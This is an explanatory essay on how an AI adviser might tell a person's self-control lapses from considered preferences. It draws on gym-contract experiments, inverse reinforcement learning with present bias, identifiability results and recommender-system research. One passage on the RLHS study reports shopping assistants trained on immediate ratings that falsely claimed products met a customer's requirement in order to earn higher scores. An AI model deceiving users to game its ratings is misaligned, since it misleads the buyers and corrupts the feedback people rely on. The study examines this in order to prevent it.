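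Before making these choices, some members saw their past gym attendance and learned that members tended to overestimate how often they would go. They became more realistic, and fewer of them accepted the contracts to go more. Carrera and colleagues estimated an average beta of 0.55. Uninformed members behaved as if they believed theirs was 0.86, and informed members as if they believed it was 0.78.

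Members randomly assigned the 12-visit contract went to the gym about 3.5 more times over the four weeks. But a member who went 11 times lost the whole $80, just like one who never went. Under the long-run criterion, which judges welfare as if present bias were absent, Carrera and colleagues estimate that people who chose this contract were on average $18.69 worse off than if they had taken the free $80. The estimated losses were $7.91 for the 8-visit contract and $10.51 for the 16-visit one. They also estimate that paying everyone a small amount per visit, set to raise attendance by the same amount, would help much more efficiently. These figures depend on a model of how members value exercise, and Carrera and colleagues don't claim that they apply to every kind of contract.

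Allcott and colleagues argue that the criticism applies less to their phone limits. Their participants set limits and kept them for 12 weeks, rather than making a single choice about something unfamiliar, and those who used limits most also scored higher on other measures of awareness of a self-control problem. This fits an earlier study of data-entry workers by Kaur, Kremer and Mullainathan, which Carrera and colleagues describe. In that study, demand for commitment was related to signs of time inconsistency only after the workers had used the contracts several times. An adviser can probably learn more from a person's second or third request for a restriction than from the first.

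Low demand is just as hard to interpret. Two people with the same report to write might both turn down a lock for different reasons. One has a beta of 0.95, so working is worth 0.95 × 10 − 8 = 1.5 and they will do it without help. The other has a beta of 0.7 but believes it is 0.9, so they expect working to be worth 1 and see no need for a lock. Working will actually be worth 0.7 × 10 − 8 = −1 to them, so they will skip the report.

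Someone who understands their present bias perfectly may also refuse the lock. Suppose the client might postpone the project, which would make finishing tonight worth −3 from the long-run perspective. If the client doesn't postpone, the lock secures a gain of 2 that the person would otherwise miss. With a 30 per cent chance of postponement, the lock is worth 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 3 = 0.5 on average. With a 50 per cent chance, it is worth −0.5, so the person is better off without it. Carrera and colleagues show that even moderate uncertainty should leave very little demand for commitment, which makes the high take-up in some experiments more suspicious.

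Predictions help to separate these cases. The person with a beta of 0.95 and the one who thinks theirs is 0.9 both expect to write the report, but only the first does. Carrera and colleagues asked gym members how often they would go and found that members overestimated on average. They also measured whether members valued a change in their behaviour. A member who expects to go 8 times should value an extra $1 per visit at about $8. If they would pay more than that, they value the push to go as well as the money. Members placed an average value of $1.78 per visit on being made to go. So they wanted some help, though their choices of contract were a poor guide to which of them wanted it.

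Signing a contract shows only that the person thought at the time that it would make them better off. They might think differently on reflection. The smokers, for instance, signed up in the street after a short survey. Their decision was good evidence that they wanted to quit, since they were also more likely than other smokers to say so, but weaker evidence that they would approve of losing their deposit if they failed. An adviser could ask separately whether someone wants to quit and whether they would approve of losing the deposit, then ask again once they have lived with the arrangement for a while.

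### Fitting the incentive to the person

If people are poor at choosing their own incentives, someone who has measured their present bias might choose better ones for them. Andreoni and colleagues tried this with door-to-door polio vaccinators in Pakistan, in *Using Preference Estimates to Customize Incentives* (2016). During a short immunisation drive, each vaccinator chose how to divide a target number of vaccinations between two days, and the researchers used these choices to estimate how each discounted future effort. In a later drive, the researchers used the estimates to set individual terms meant to lead each vaccinator to do the same amount of work on both days.

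They did this by changing how much a postponed vaccination counted towards the target. A vaccinator who gives tomorrow's effort 0.7 times the weight of today's will leave more than half of the work until tomorrow if vaccinations count the same on either day. If a vaccination done tomorrow counts as only 0.7 of one done today, the lower reward exactly offsets the lower weight on effort, and the vaccinator will split the work evenly, assuming that each extra vaccination in a day is more tiring than the last. Someone who gives both days equal weight needs no adjustment, and the same terms would push them into doing too much on the first day.

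Vaccinators whose terms matched their own discounting came significantly closer to the intended even split than those whose terms didn't. This is the closest precedent for a personalised AI adviser, because it shows that a few choices about real work can be enough to predict which incentive will change a person's behaviour. By contrast, the gym members' choices of contract were largely unrelated to their estimated present bias.

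But the even split was the goal of the people running the experiment. The vaccinators hadn't asked for it, and some might have had a good reason to do more on one of the days, such as a sick child at home. The method would have worked equally well for an uneven split or a heavier workload. An adviser that measures how someone discounts the future can work out how to move them towards a goal, but it still has to learn from them which goal they would choose.

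## Can an AI tell a lapse from a preference by watching behaviour?

An AI adviser can't always learn a person's goals by watching what they do, because a lapse and a considered choice can look the same from outside. The adviser could ask about those goals instead, but asking would be more trouble for everyone than watching, and an assistant on a phone or laptop can already observe a great deal.

Suppose Ana and Ben each have a report to write tonight, which would bring each of them 10 units of benefit tomorrow. Ana, from the earlier example, has a beta of 0.7 and the report takes her 8 units of effort, so writing is worth 0.7 × 10 − 8 = −1 to her. Ben has no present bias, but he finds the work more tiring and it takes him 11 units of effort, so writing is worth 10 − 11 = −1 to him. Both skip the report, but only Ana has lapsed, because Ben would stand by his choice.

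An adviser that confuses them can do harm. A penalty of 1.1 units tonight for not writing would get either to write, but from the long-run perspective, Ana would end up with 2 and Ben with −1. Making the work easier would not reveal the difference, because an outline that saves 1.5 units of effort raises the value of writing to 0.5 for both.

Yesterday, Ana thought writing was worth 1.4 and put it in her calendar, while Ben thought it was worth −1 and didn't. In this example, only what they planned the day before distinguishes them.

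### Working backwards from choices

In reinforcement learning, a programmer specifies a reward for each outcome, and a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from someone's actions and looks for the rewards, or values, that would explain them. Rawat and Rust (2026) write in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced it in 2000, and that economists had already been solving much the same problem under another name. The largest published application Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, whose engineers used 110 million trips to learn how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent.

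The method needs an assumption about how values produce actions. Most versions allow for some randomness, because a single odd choice would make the inference fail if people were assumed to always choose what they value most. These versions make the probability of an action proportional to e^(α × value), where a higher α means that the person more reliably picks the best option. With α at 1, Ana and Ben each have a 27 per cent chance of writing on any given night, so an AI couldn't tell them apart even by watching them for a month.

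Calendar entries do help. If people make plans by the same noisy rule, Ana has an 80 per cent chance of scheduling the report and Ben has a 27 per cent chance. An adviser that began with even odds between the two profiles would be 75 per cent confident of Ana's after one such entry and 90 per cent after two.

A standard method would ignore this, because it assumes that nobody has present bias. It can only treat Ana's repeated plans, or her repeated failures to follow them, as random error. Choosing a road probably involves little temptation, so the assumption does little harm in Google Maps. It does more harm with someone who smokes every day and wishes they could stop. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) points out that a program could predict that person's smoking very well and still be wrong about what they value.

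### Allowing for temptation

Evans and colleagues built one of the early methods that allow for time inconsistency. They simulated a diner walking across a small grid of streets with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut chain. The diner chooses each step by the noisy rule above and discounts hyperbolically, giving anything *d* steps away a weight of 1/(1 + *kd*). Each restaurant has one value on arrival and another a step later, so the diner can enjoy a donut and then regret it.

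A made-up example shows how this produces a lapse. Let *k* be 1. The donut is worth 6 on arrival and −4 a step later, and the café is worth 3 on arrival and another 3 a step later. At the start, the donut shop is three steps away and the café is five. The route to the café passes the donut shop.

| | Total value | Seen from the start | Seen from the donut shop's door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donut shop | 2 | 0.70 | 4.00 |
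| Vegetarian café | 6 | 0.93 | 1.75 |

A naive diner sets out for the café and ends up eating a donut. A sophisticated diner takes a detour around the donut shop's door if there is one, because the café is still worth 0.80 from the start even when the walk takes six steps instead of five.

An observer can learn more from each diner's route than from the meal at the end. In the paper's version, the naive diner skips the nearer donut branch, walks towards the café and then goes into the other branch. Someone who simply wanted a donut would have gone to the nearer one. The sophisticated diner takes a long route to the café, which makes little sense unless there was something to avoid on the short one.

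The program works backwards from walks like these by considering many possible diners, each with a value for every restaurant, beliefs about which places are open, a discount strength *k*, a noise level α and a type (naive, sophisticated or free of discounting). It starts by treating every combination within set limits as equally likely, then calculates how probable the observed walk would be under each one and updates the odds. It estimates values and biases together because neither can be inferred without the other. For example, the diner who gave in at the second branch must be either very erratic or naive. If they are naive, they must value the café more than the donut, or they wouldn't have set out for it, but not by enough to walk past the donut shop.

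The best-known test used three outings by the same diner, who ate at the donut shop twice and once took a longer route to the café. The program gave a probability of 0.59 to a preference for the café, even though the diner ate there less often, because someone who likes the café but is prone to temptation would make all three trips, including the detour. A version that did not allow for time inconsistency favoured the donut shop and could account for the detour only as noise.

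Evans and colleagues then showed the same outings to 50 people, and 54 per cent of them also thought that the diner preferred the café. This is weak evidence for the agreement with the program that the researchers report. Their margin of error, 7 percentage points either way, includes an even split, and the usual margin would be about twice as wide if each person gave one answer. The program's own figure isn't far above a half either. It rises if the program starts with a lower probability that the diner is very erratic, so it depends partly on an assumption that can't be tested using the outings.

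The other two experiments suggest that people think of temptation mainly when they know someone's past choices. In one, 120 people saw the diner go to the café on two outings and then stop for a donut on a later one. They rated temptation as the best explanation. In the other, 71 people saw a single walk and knew nothing about the diner's history or beliefs. They wrote about temptation less often than they wrote that the diner was mistaken about which places were open or just liked that branch better. The program ranked the explanations similarly, because giving in to temptation requires the values to fall within a narrow range. The same is true of Ana's report, since she makes a plan and breaks it only if the benefit is between 8 and about 11.4. An adviser that has seen one skipped report should therefore consider ordinary explanations before it suspects a lapse.

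These tests also measured agreement with onlookers. The diner was imaginary and had no reflective preference beyond the numbers the researchers gave it. Evans and colleagues say the field needs a better standard than other people's guesses, and realistic settings to replace the grid.

### When a method assumes that people are rational

In *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2*, Peysakhovich (2018) asked what happens when an assistant uses the wrong model of the person it is trying to help. His model of a person has a fast, automatic system and a slower, deliberate one. The deliberate system incurs a penalty when it overrules the automatic one, much like the control cost in Gul and Pesendorfer's model.

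In his example, a dieter chooses between a donut and a kale smoothie. The donut is worth 1 and the smoothie 0 to the automatic system, while to the deliberate system they are worth −1 and 1. Overruling the automatic system lowers an option's overall value by ψ for each unit of pleasure that system misses. If the dieter will eat the snack right away, the donut is worth −1 overall and the smoothie 1 − ψ, so the dieter chooses the smoothie when ψ is at most 2.

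If the snack is for tomorrow, both systems discount it, the automatic one more steeply. Suppose a day's delay leaves 0.6 of the value for the automatic system and 0.99 for the deliberate one. The penalty for choosing kale shrinks to 0.6ψ while the deliberate system's gain hardly changes, so the dieter now chooses kale if ψ is at most 2 × 0.99/0.6 = 3.3. A dieter whose ψ lies between 2 and 3.3 will eat a donut today and order kale for tomorrow.

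Peysakhovich next put a donut and a kale smoothie on a grid, with ψ set at 5. A simulated dieter who starts beside the donut eats it, while one who starts further away walks round it to reach the kale. If the automatic system expects to be overruled later, the dieter passes one step from the donut. If it expects to get the donut in the end, each step closer makes it harder to turn away, so the dieter keeps a greater distance.

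He generated 50 walks from every starting square and gave them to several inference methods, along with the true discount rates. The method that assumed a rational dieter inferred that the dieter liked donuts, because it could not otherwise account for the walks that began beside the donut and ended in eating it. If an assistant relying on this result had to choose between giving the dieter a donut and giving them nothing, it would give the donut, which is worse than nothing by the deliberate system's values. An adviser that made the same mistake about Ana might clear the report from her calendar and turn down similar projects for her.

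The methods that used the correct two-system model found that only the automatic system liked donuts. But a two-system model that wrongly assumed the automatic system expected to get its way made the same error as the rational method, while one that made the opposite mistake still got the order of preferences right. So an adviser could allow for temptation, get a detail of it wrong, and do no better than if it had ignored temptation.

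This simulation is several years old, and the successful methods were given the form of the model that produced the data. Nobody knows the corresponding facts about a real dieter. Peysakhovich also assumed that the deliberate system's values are the person's true ones, and he acknowledges that his judgements about what helps the dieter depend on this assumption. His method can estimate each system's values, but it can't establish which system an assistant should serve.

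### Why more watching doesn't settle it

How much of this rests on assumptions became clearer when Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, removed them. They divide any explanation of behaviour into a set of values and a "planner", which is whatever turns the values into actions, including all the person's biases. An observer sees only the two combined. Armstrong and Mindermann show that any values whatsoever can explain any behaviour, as long as the observer is free to choose the planner. If Ana plans reports and then skips them, all of these explanations fit:

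- she wants the reports written, and present bias gets in the way;
- she is perfectly rational and wants exactly what she does, which is to plan reports and skip them;
- she has no preferences and acts out of habit;
- she wants the opposite of everything she does, and unfailingly picks the worst option by her own standards.

More data won't eliminate any of the competing explanations of a person's behaviour, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation. They also use a result from Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever policy an adviser follows, the person might have values that would make that policy at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

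Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help an observer rule out the silly ones. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the values and the planner together. Once a program can reproduce Ana's behaviour, it takes very little extra code to add "and she wants whatever she does" or "and she wants nothing". Reversing both the values and the planner also takes little code, so the explanation on which she always picks the worst option is about as simple as the one on which she is trying to do well.

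A realistic account of a person is probably longer than the silly explanations. It has to specify how strong each bias is and when it operates, and people disagree about these details across and within cultures, and even change their own minds about them. This part of the argument is a plausible conjecture. The proof about the silly explanations also assumes a reasonable programming language, since somebody could design one in which the realistic account was the shortest.

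People do manage to judge one another's motives, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that people must share assumptions they didn't get from observation alone. They call these assumptions normative because they concern what counts as reasonable behaviour. The diner program has some of these assumptions built in. It allows for diners who are naive, sophisticated, mistaken or erratic, but not for a diner who systematically seeks out the worst meal. With that restriction, three outings can provide some evidence of what the diner likes.

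Some normative assumptions are much less obvious than that one. The calendar separated Ana from Ben. A third person, Cara, has no present bias but always underestimates her work. She expects a report to take 8 units of effort and plans to write it. When she sits down to write, she finds it takes 11, as it does every time, so she skips it. Her plans and skipped reports look just like Ana's, but Cara's mistake was in the plan, and she was right to skip the report. An adviser that treats plans as a guide to what people really want will push Cara into writing reports that aren't worth the effort. If it instead trusts the choices people make on the night, it won't help Ana with her lapses.

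If Cara learns from experience, her early choices will also be a poor guide to her values because she is still working out how to get what she wants. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study an observer who tries to infer the preferences of someone in this position. They prove that some inference methods come with guarantees if the person improves in certain ways over time, and that in other cases no such guarantee is possible. So an adviser has reason to be cautious about drawing conclusions from someone's first few weeks in a new job or on a new diet.

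One way forward is to look at how a person reached a decision as well as what they decided. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player who calls with a very strong hand. She may want the money and believe that her opponent probably holds weaker cards. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the one hand that beats hers. Her move is the same in both cases, but anyone who could read her reasoning would know what she wanted. An adviser sees traces of reasoning too. If Cara opens the brief, checks how much is left and closes it again, that looks more like a judgement about the work than if she had drifted to a video. But somebody still has to decide what each trace means, and a tired person may check the brief only to find an excuse.

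### A limit that remains when the bias is known

*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) proves that an adviser can't in general escape these problems by watching alone, even if it knows exactly how a person discounts the future.

They illustrate time inconsistency with someone deciding whether to join a gym. There are three successive steps: buying the membership is worth −1, exercising −16 and enjoying the results 30. Going home at any point is worth 0 and ends the process. The person discounts hyperbolically with *k* = 1, so at the start the three steps have weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3. The whole plan is then worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, which is better than going home. Once the person has the membership, exercising and then enjoying the results is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better.

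A resolute person buys the membership and exercises, a naive one buys it and goes home, and a sophisticated one goes home without buying.

Suppose an adviser watches the naive person for years, and knows their discount curve and how noisy their choices are. It can learn that buying is worth 1 to them at the front desk and that exercising is worth −1 once they are a member, but it can't infer the values behind those two numbers from the numbers alone. The second person in this table, who isn't in the paper, likes having a membership, mildly dislikes exercise and gets nothing out of it afterwards.

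| | Buying | Exercising | Results | Buying, seen at the desk | Exercising, seen as a member | Best course without discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skalse and Abate's gym-goer | −1 | −16 | 30 | 1 | −1 | buy and exercise |
| Someone who likes being a member | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | buy and go home |

The second person doesn't plan to exercise, so their figures at the desk come entirely from the pleasure of joining. The two people behave identically, even in how often they make random mistakes. But an adviser that judges them without discounting should get the first to exercise, for a total of 13, and leave the second alone. The purchase looked like a plan to exercise, as Ana's calendar entry looked like a plan to write, but some people enjoy taking such a step without planning to follow through.

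Skalse and Abate prove that such a double always exists under fairly broad conditions. For any set of values a person might have, there is another that produces exactly the same behaviour but recommends something different under a different discount curve. This is true however much data the adviser collects. Their theorem makes the following assumptions:

- the situation has a limited number of states and actions and always ends within a fixed number of steps;
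- the person is resolute, naive or sophisticated, and chooses with the kind of noise described above;
- at least one of the person's choices affects what happens next;
- the person's discount curve and the one used to judge their welfare differ in how much weight they give the next step relative to the present.

If the curves agree about the next step and differ only later, a weaker theorem applies, and the problem arises in some situations but not necessarily all. Skalse and Abate leave open what happens when there is no fixed end, as is the case in much of life.

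The last assumption matters most for an adviser. Even when a person discounts exponentially, more than one set of rewards can fit their behaviour. This ambiguity is harmless if the adviser keeps to the person's own discounting in the same situation, because every set that fits leads to the same recommendation. But to help someone with a lapse, the adviser has to judge their choices by a different discount curve from the one they act on. That requires separating the person's rewards from their bias, and the adviser can't learn enough from watching to do so.

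This doesn't contradict the diner program's result. Evans and colleagues attached values to the restaurants and limited how large those values could be, which rules out many of the doubles. The theorem allows every action to have its own value, including buying a membership. An adviser can narrow the possibilities similarly, for instance by assuming that nobody enjoys putting reports in a calendar, but its conclusions then depend on that assumption being right.

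### What extra evidence would help

Changing when the benefit arrives would distinguish Ana from Ben and Cara better than watching more of the same evenings. Suppose a client promises to read the report and respond tonight. Ana no longer discounts the benefit, so writing is worth 10 − 8 = 2 and she writes. For Ben and Cara it is still worth −1. The same change would distinguish the gym-goer from the person who likes being a member. If the results of exercise came immediately, exercising would be worth 14 to the first and −1 to the second.

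Some theory supports this approach. Rawat and Rust describe a 2021 proof by Cao and co-authors that an observer can recover a person's values, apart from a constant, by watching them in two environments that work differently enough. The proof assumes exponential discounting, as Skalse and Abate note, so it is encouraging for someone like Ana but not a guarantee. Rawat and Rust also mention a 2024 result by Yao and co-authors that an observer can recover both the values and the discounting of experts by watching ones who plan over different lengths of time. That result is less useful to a personal adviser, because the adviser's other users don't share Ana's reasons for writing reports.

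An adviser can seldom change when benefits arrive, but it could compare how Ana handles reports that bring quick thanks with how she handles reports that benefit her months later. It would have to account for other differences between the reports. If she writes reports for a friendly client but puts off those for a hostile one, the timing of the benefits may not explain the delay.

Sometimes the adviser can help without knowing which explanation is right. Rawat and Rust report that some predictions hold for every set of values that fits the data, while others change when the situation does. For example, with the outline that saves 1.5 units of effort, Ana and Ben both write, and from the long-run perspective Ana gains 3.5 and Ben gains 0.5. Cara's effort falls to 9.5, so she also gains 0.5. The penalty of 1.1 helps only Ana. An adviser that can't tell a lapse from a preference should therefore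 start with help that would be welcome in either case.

For anything more forceful, the adviser needs at least one value that it didn't infer from the choices themselves. Economists often assume they know what one action in each situation is worth and calculate the rest from that. Rawat and Rust warn that if the assumption is wrong, the calculated values will be wrong even though they fit the behaviour perfectly. In the gym example, an adviser that treats going home as worth 0 needs only one more number. If it knows that the results are worth 30, it can calculate from the two figures it learned by watching that exercising is worth −16 and buying −1. But it can't learn what the results are worth by watching, because they come after the exercise, when there is no decision left to observe. It would have to find out in some other way, such as asking the person afterwards.

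## What else can show what a person wants on reflection?

When an adviser can't tell a lapse from a preference by watching what people do, it can consider the plans they make in advance, the ideals they describe in surveys, their judgements afterwards, and whether they return to something once the impulse has passed. Each kind of evidence can mislead, but in different ways, so an adviser can use one to check another.

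Ana, Ben and Cara all skip writing a report tonight, although Ana and Cara had put it in their calendars. If the adviser asks the next morning whether they wish they had written it, only Ana should say yes, because the other two find the work too tiring to be worthwhile. The adviser needs both the calendars and the answers to tell all three apart, since Ana and Cara made the same plan and Ben and Cara give the same answer.

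### Plans and ideals

A plan shows what someone prefers while temptation is still distant. But people tend to underestimate later urges when they are calm, as participants did in Cerrone and colleagues' transcription experiment.

A plan can also be a poor guide to what is good for a person if they underestimated an urge when making it. In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, Ana would be worse off struggling through the report than skipping it. If she ignored that struggle when planning, her plan is good evidence that she wants the report written, but weak evidence that she would approve of spending the evening fighting the urge to stop.

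A broken plan also doesn't show that the person never meant it. *Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2024) describes how one of its authors ordered *Lawrence of Arabia*, which is nearly four hours long, from a DVD rental service and returned it unwatched four months later. They eventually watched it on a 15-hour flight. They wanted to see the film, but on an ordinary evening they wanted to do other things more.

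Ideals are even easier to state than plans, because people don't have to set aside time for them. Ben might say that he would ideally write every report, and still be right to skip one that takes him 11 units of effort. People may also describe ideals that sound respectable rather than the ones they hold.

In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) tested whether stated ideals are a useful guide anyway. They showed 52 social media posts of news articles to 898 people and asked how much they actually wanted to read each article and how much they would ideally want to. They then trained models to predict both answers from a person's reactions to other posts.

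In the main experiment, 6,488 new people reacted to 42 posts and received one recommendation from the remaining ten articles. The researchers chose this article at random or by predicting either the person's actual preference or their ideal preference. Everyone had to read the article, whether or not they had chosen to. The table covers the 2,504 people for whom the two models picked different articles and who received one of those picks. All figures except those in the first row are average ratings on a seven-point scale.

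| | Article chosen by actual preference | Article chosen by ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read it | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

The model of ideal preferences was more likely to recommend tips on personal finance, and the model of actual preferences was more likely to recommend a story about a paternity scandal. People enjoyed the second kind of article more but felt better off after reading the first kind. They also said they would pay about a fifth more per month for the service based on ideal preferences.

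The result shows that an adviser can predict someone's ideals from a short series of reactions, and that those ideals help predict how the person will judge the experience later. But someone who claims to want finance tips because it sounds respectable may claim to be better off for the same reason. The study also measured what people said they would do after a single article, not whether they came back or used the tips.

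People could also tell a recommender what they want in their own words. *CTRL-Rec* (2025) is about controlling recommender systems with natural language. Someone could then ask for fewer stories about scandals without having to change what they click on, though a request typed in a calm moment can be as unrealistic as any other stated ideal.

### Judgements after the event

Someone looking back doesn't have to predict what an experience will be like, but their judgement may depend on luck. Suppose Ana's report takes 8 units of effort and has an 80 per cent chance of bringing 12.5 units of benefit and a 20 per cent chance of bringing nothing because the client cancels. The average benefit is still 10, which exceeds the effort by 2. But one time in five, she will have worked for nothing and may wish she had taken the evening off. The adviser should ask whether she would make the same choice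 again knowing only what she knew then, and look at more than one evening.

Memory can distort the answer too. If the effort seems 30 per cent smaller by the next morning, Ben's 11 units will look like 7.7, and he will regret skipping a report that wasn't worth writing. The adviser could check by asking him straight after he finishes a report, while he still remembers how tiring it was.

Chatbots have a related problem. In a common form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a conversation when it ends, before they know how the advice will turn out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that training on these ratings rewards a chatbot for making people too optimistic. In their alternative, the rating comes after a language model simulates what the user would do and what would happen next.

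They trained shopping assistants both ways, using a language model in place of human raters. As training on immediate ratings went on, the ratings rose but the simulated customers made worse purchases. In one example, the assistant falsely claimed that two products had the 8K resolution the customer needed. The assistant trained with simulated hindsight truthfully said that none of the products had it.

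Liang and colleagues then ran a study with 200 people. Each person received a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and questioned one of the two assistants before deciding whether to buy. They rated the assistant straight away, and again after the buyers had learned whether their purchase met the requirement. The first ratings were almost identical, at 3.74 out of 5 for the assistant trained on immediate feedback and 3.69 for the one trained with hindsight. In the second ratings, the first assistant fell to 2.65, while the other scored 3.71. The researchers also measured regret by asking buyers whether they would keep or return the item. The regret rate was 64 per cent for the first assistant and 23 per cent for the second.

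An adviser trained on immediate ratings could go wrong in the same way. Telling Ana that one evening off won't matter might please her tonight and earn a good rating. But the shoppers' problem was false information, not self-control. The researchers had also given the shoppers their requirements, so it was easy to work out which purchases they would regret. To simulate Ana's hindsight, a model would have to predict how she will feel tomorrow about skipping the report. It can't do that well unless it already knows whether she is more like Ben.

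The method still offers some protection. The simulated outcome doesn't depend on what the assistant told the user, so the assistant can't earn a better rating by making the future sound rosier. The method would stop an adviser from learning to flatter Ana, but it wouldn't correct a mistaken idea of what she values.

### More use, less benefit

Surveys are slow and people tire of them, so online platforms rely mostly on how long people stay. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) showed why this measure can mislead even a platform run only to make people happy.

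In their model, an impulsive part and a reflective part of the user share control of a feed. After each item, the impulsive part moves straight on to the next one with probability p. Otherwise, the reflective part decides whether to stay. While the reflective part is interested, it gets an average value of v from each item, and after each item it still wants more with probability q. Once it has had enough, it gets nothing from further items. Every item also takes time that would have been worth W elsewhere.

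On average, the user watches 1/(1 − q) items that they want, gaining v − W from each, and then p/(1 − p) items that they don't want, losing W on each. The average net benefit of a session is therefore

(v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p),

and its average length is

1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p).

If the net benefit would be negative, the reflective part foresees this and the user doesn't open the feed at all.

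Suppose v is 2 and W is 1. The first row of the table describes a feed with no impulsive pull, and the others show what happens when the platform changes it.

| Feed | p | q | Items wanted | Items watched | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 0.875 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Harder to leave | 0.75 | 0.8 | 5 | 8 | 2 |
| Much harder to leave | 0.9 | 0.8 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

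Two of the changes lengthen the session from 5 items to 8. One raises the user's benefit to 8 and the other cuts it to 2, but a platform that measures only session length can't tell them apart. If the platform keeps making the feed harder to leave, sessions grow to 10 items, and the user gains nothing from them. Beyond that point, the user quits. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest this could explain why some of a platform's heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts.

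A longer session can be worse even for a user with no impulsive part. Five instructional videos worth 2 each give a net benefit of 5, after subtracting 1 for watching each video. If the platform spreads the same lesson over ten videos worth 1.4 each, the user watches twice as many and gains only 4. The user needed all ten to learn what they came for, so watching them wasn't a lapse.

The kind of help that works depends on the content. Suppose more gripping videos are also more enjoyable, with v = 2 + 0.8p. With q still at 0.8, the net benefit rises from 5 when p is 0 to 6 when p is 0.5, then falls back to 5 when p is 0.75. An adviser that removed everything gripping would make this user worse off than one that left some of it in.

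Breaks also help in some feeds but not others. Kleinberg and colleagues treat a break as an item with little value and little pull that leaves the user's interest intact. If one item in ten is a break worth nothing, the net benefit of the feed that is harder to leave rises from 2 to about 2.4. The net benefit of the original feed falls from 5 to about 4.4, because there the break only wastes the user's time.

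The adviser therefore needs to know what kind of feed the person is using. It could ask how many items the person meant to view and compare that with how many they viewed, which would be 5 and 8 in the third row. It could also check whether people tend to leave at a break, or whether autoplay lengthens sessions of celebrity gossip much more than sessions of science videos.

Kleinberg and colleagues also suggest checking whether people are happier after long sessions than after short ones. This test can miss a lot of harm. In the third row, the pull of the feed leaves the user 3 units worse off per session, but they would still be happier on average after a long session, because their interest lasted on more of those evenings.

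### Coming back later

A person who has lost an evening to a gripping feed may not want to repeat it, so later visits could show whether they found it worthwhile. *System-2 Recommenders* (Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a method. In its model, each visit makes another more likely through two effects. One depends on how gripping the content was and fades quickly, while the other depends on how much the person valued it and fades slowly. In most of the paper's simulations, the first effect falls to 2 per cent of its starting strength after one unit of time and the second to 37 per cent. An early return could be due to either effect, but a late one is more likely to mean that the person valued the content.

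Agarwal and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, enough data on visits will separate value from pull. They tested the method on simulated users whose behavior followed the model. Recommendations based on estimated value got the highest possible score. Recommendations based on value and pull combined, their stand-in for engagement, scored little more than half as much when the two conflicted even slightly.

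The method may be hard to use for one person. In an experiment with about a million visits by a single simulated user, it estimated the user's tastes badly when both boosts faded at the same speed. Someone who opened an app ten times a day would need about 280 years to make that many visits. The researchers suggest pooling data from people who behave similarly, but that could group Ana with Ben, since they behave similarly when they skip reports.

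People also return for reasons other than value. A compulsive gambler may come back for years, and Agarwal and colleagues say they don't model long-term addiction. Someone who has used a video to fix a tap may never need it again, however useful it was. An adviser would learn more from an unprompted return, such as Ana opening a saved article without a notification.

### Combining choices with ratings

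At a conference in September 2025, Anwar and colleagues presented a method that uses both people's choices and their ratings. They assume that an item's lasting value and its temptation both affect whether people choose it and how they rate it afterwards, but that lasting value counts for more in the rating.

Suppose value has a weight of 0.25 in choices and 0.75 in ratings, with temptation making up the rest. If a video scores 5 on choices and 3 on ratings, its value must be 2 and its temptation 6. The answer depends on the weights. If ratings reflected value alone, the same scores would mean a value of 3. The researchers' program estimates the weights and the values together, but it has to assume that ratings depend more on value than choices do.

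Their recommender also takes into account what the person would do otherwise. For example, a lecture might have a value of 8 and a 10 per cent chance of being chosen, while a popular science programme has a value of 5 and a 60 per cent chance. If the person would otherwise gamble online, with a value of 0, recommending the lecture gives an average value of 0.8 and recommending the programme gives 3. If they would otherwise revise for an exam, with a value of 9, the averages are 8.9 and 6.6. In that case the recommender should suggest the lecture, mainly because the person will probably ignore the suggestion and revise.

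In a test with 1,000 simulated users, this method gave them more lasting value than recommenders that used only value, temptation, ratings or clicks. It also did better in a test using real film ratings, but the researchers had to simulate the users' choices, and they treated their own estimates as the truth about each user.

Livella, Bolis and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives*, put less weight on learning what each person values. They pair two modules, one rewarded when a user accepts its recommendations and the other penalised when use goes on too long. In simulations, training the two together reduced addiction-like behaviour without sacrificing engagement. But the designers decided in advance that long sessions were harmful, so an adviser built this way could treat a film night as a problem even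 if Ana had looked forward to it all week.

### When the evidence disagrees

The news readers clicked on and enjoyed one kind of article, but ideally wanted to read another kind and later judged it more favourably. Suppose Ana shows the same pattern with television. She saves documentaries and says she would ideally watch more of them, but most evenings she watches comedies and enjoys them. Afterwards she says she could have spent the time better.

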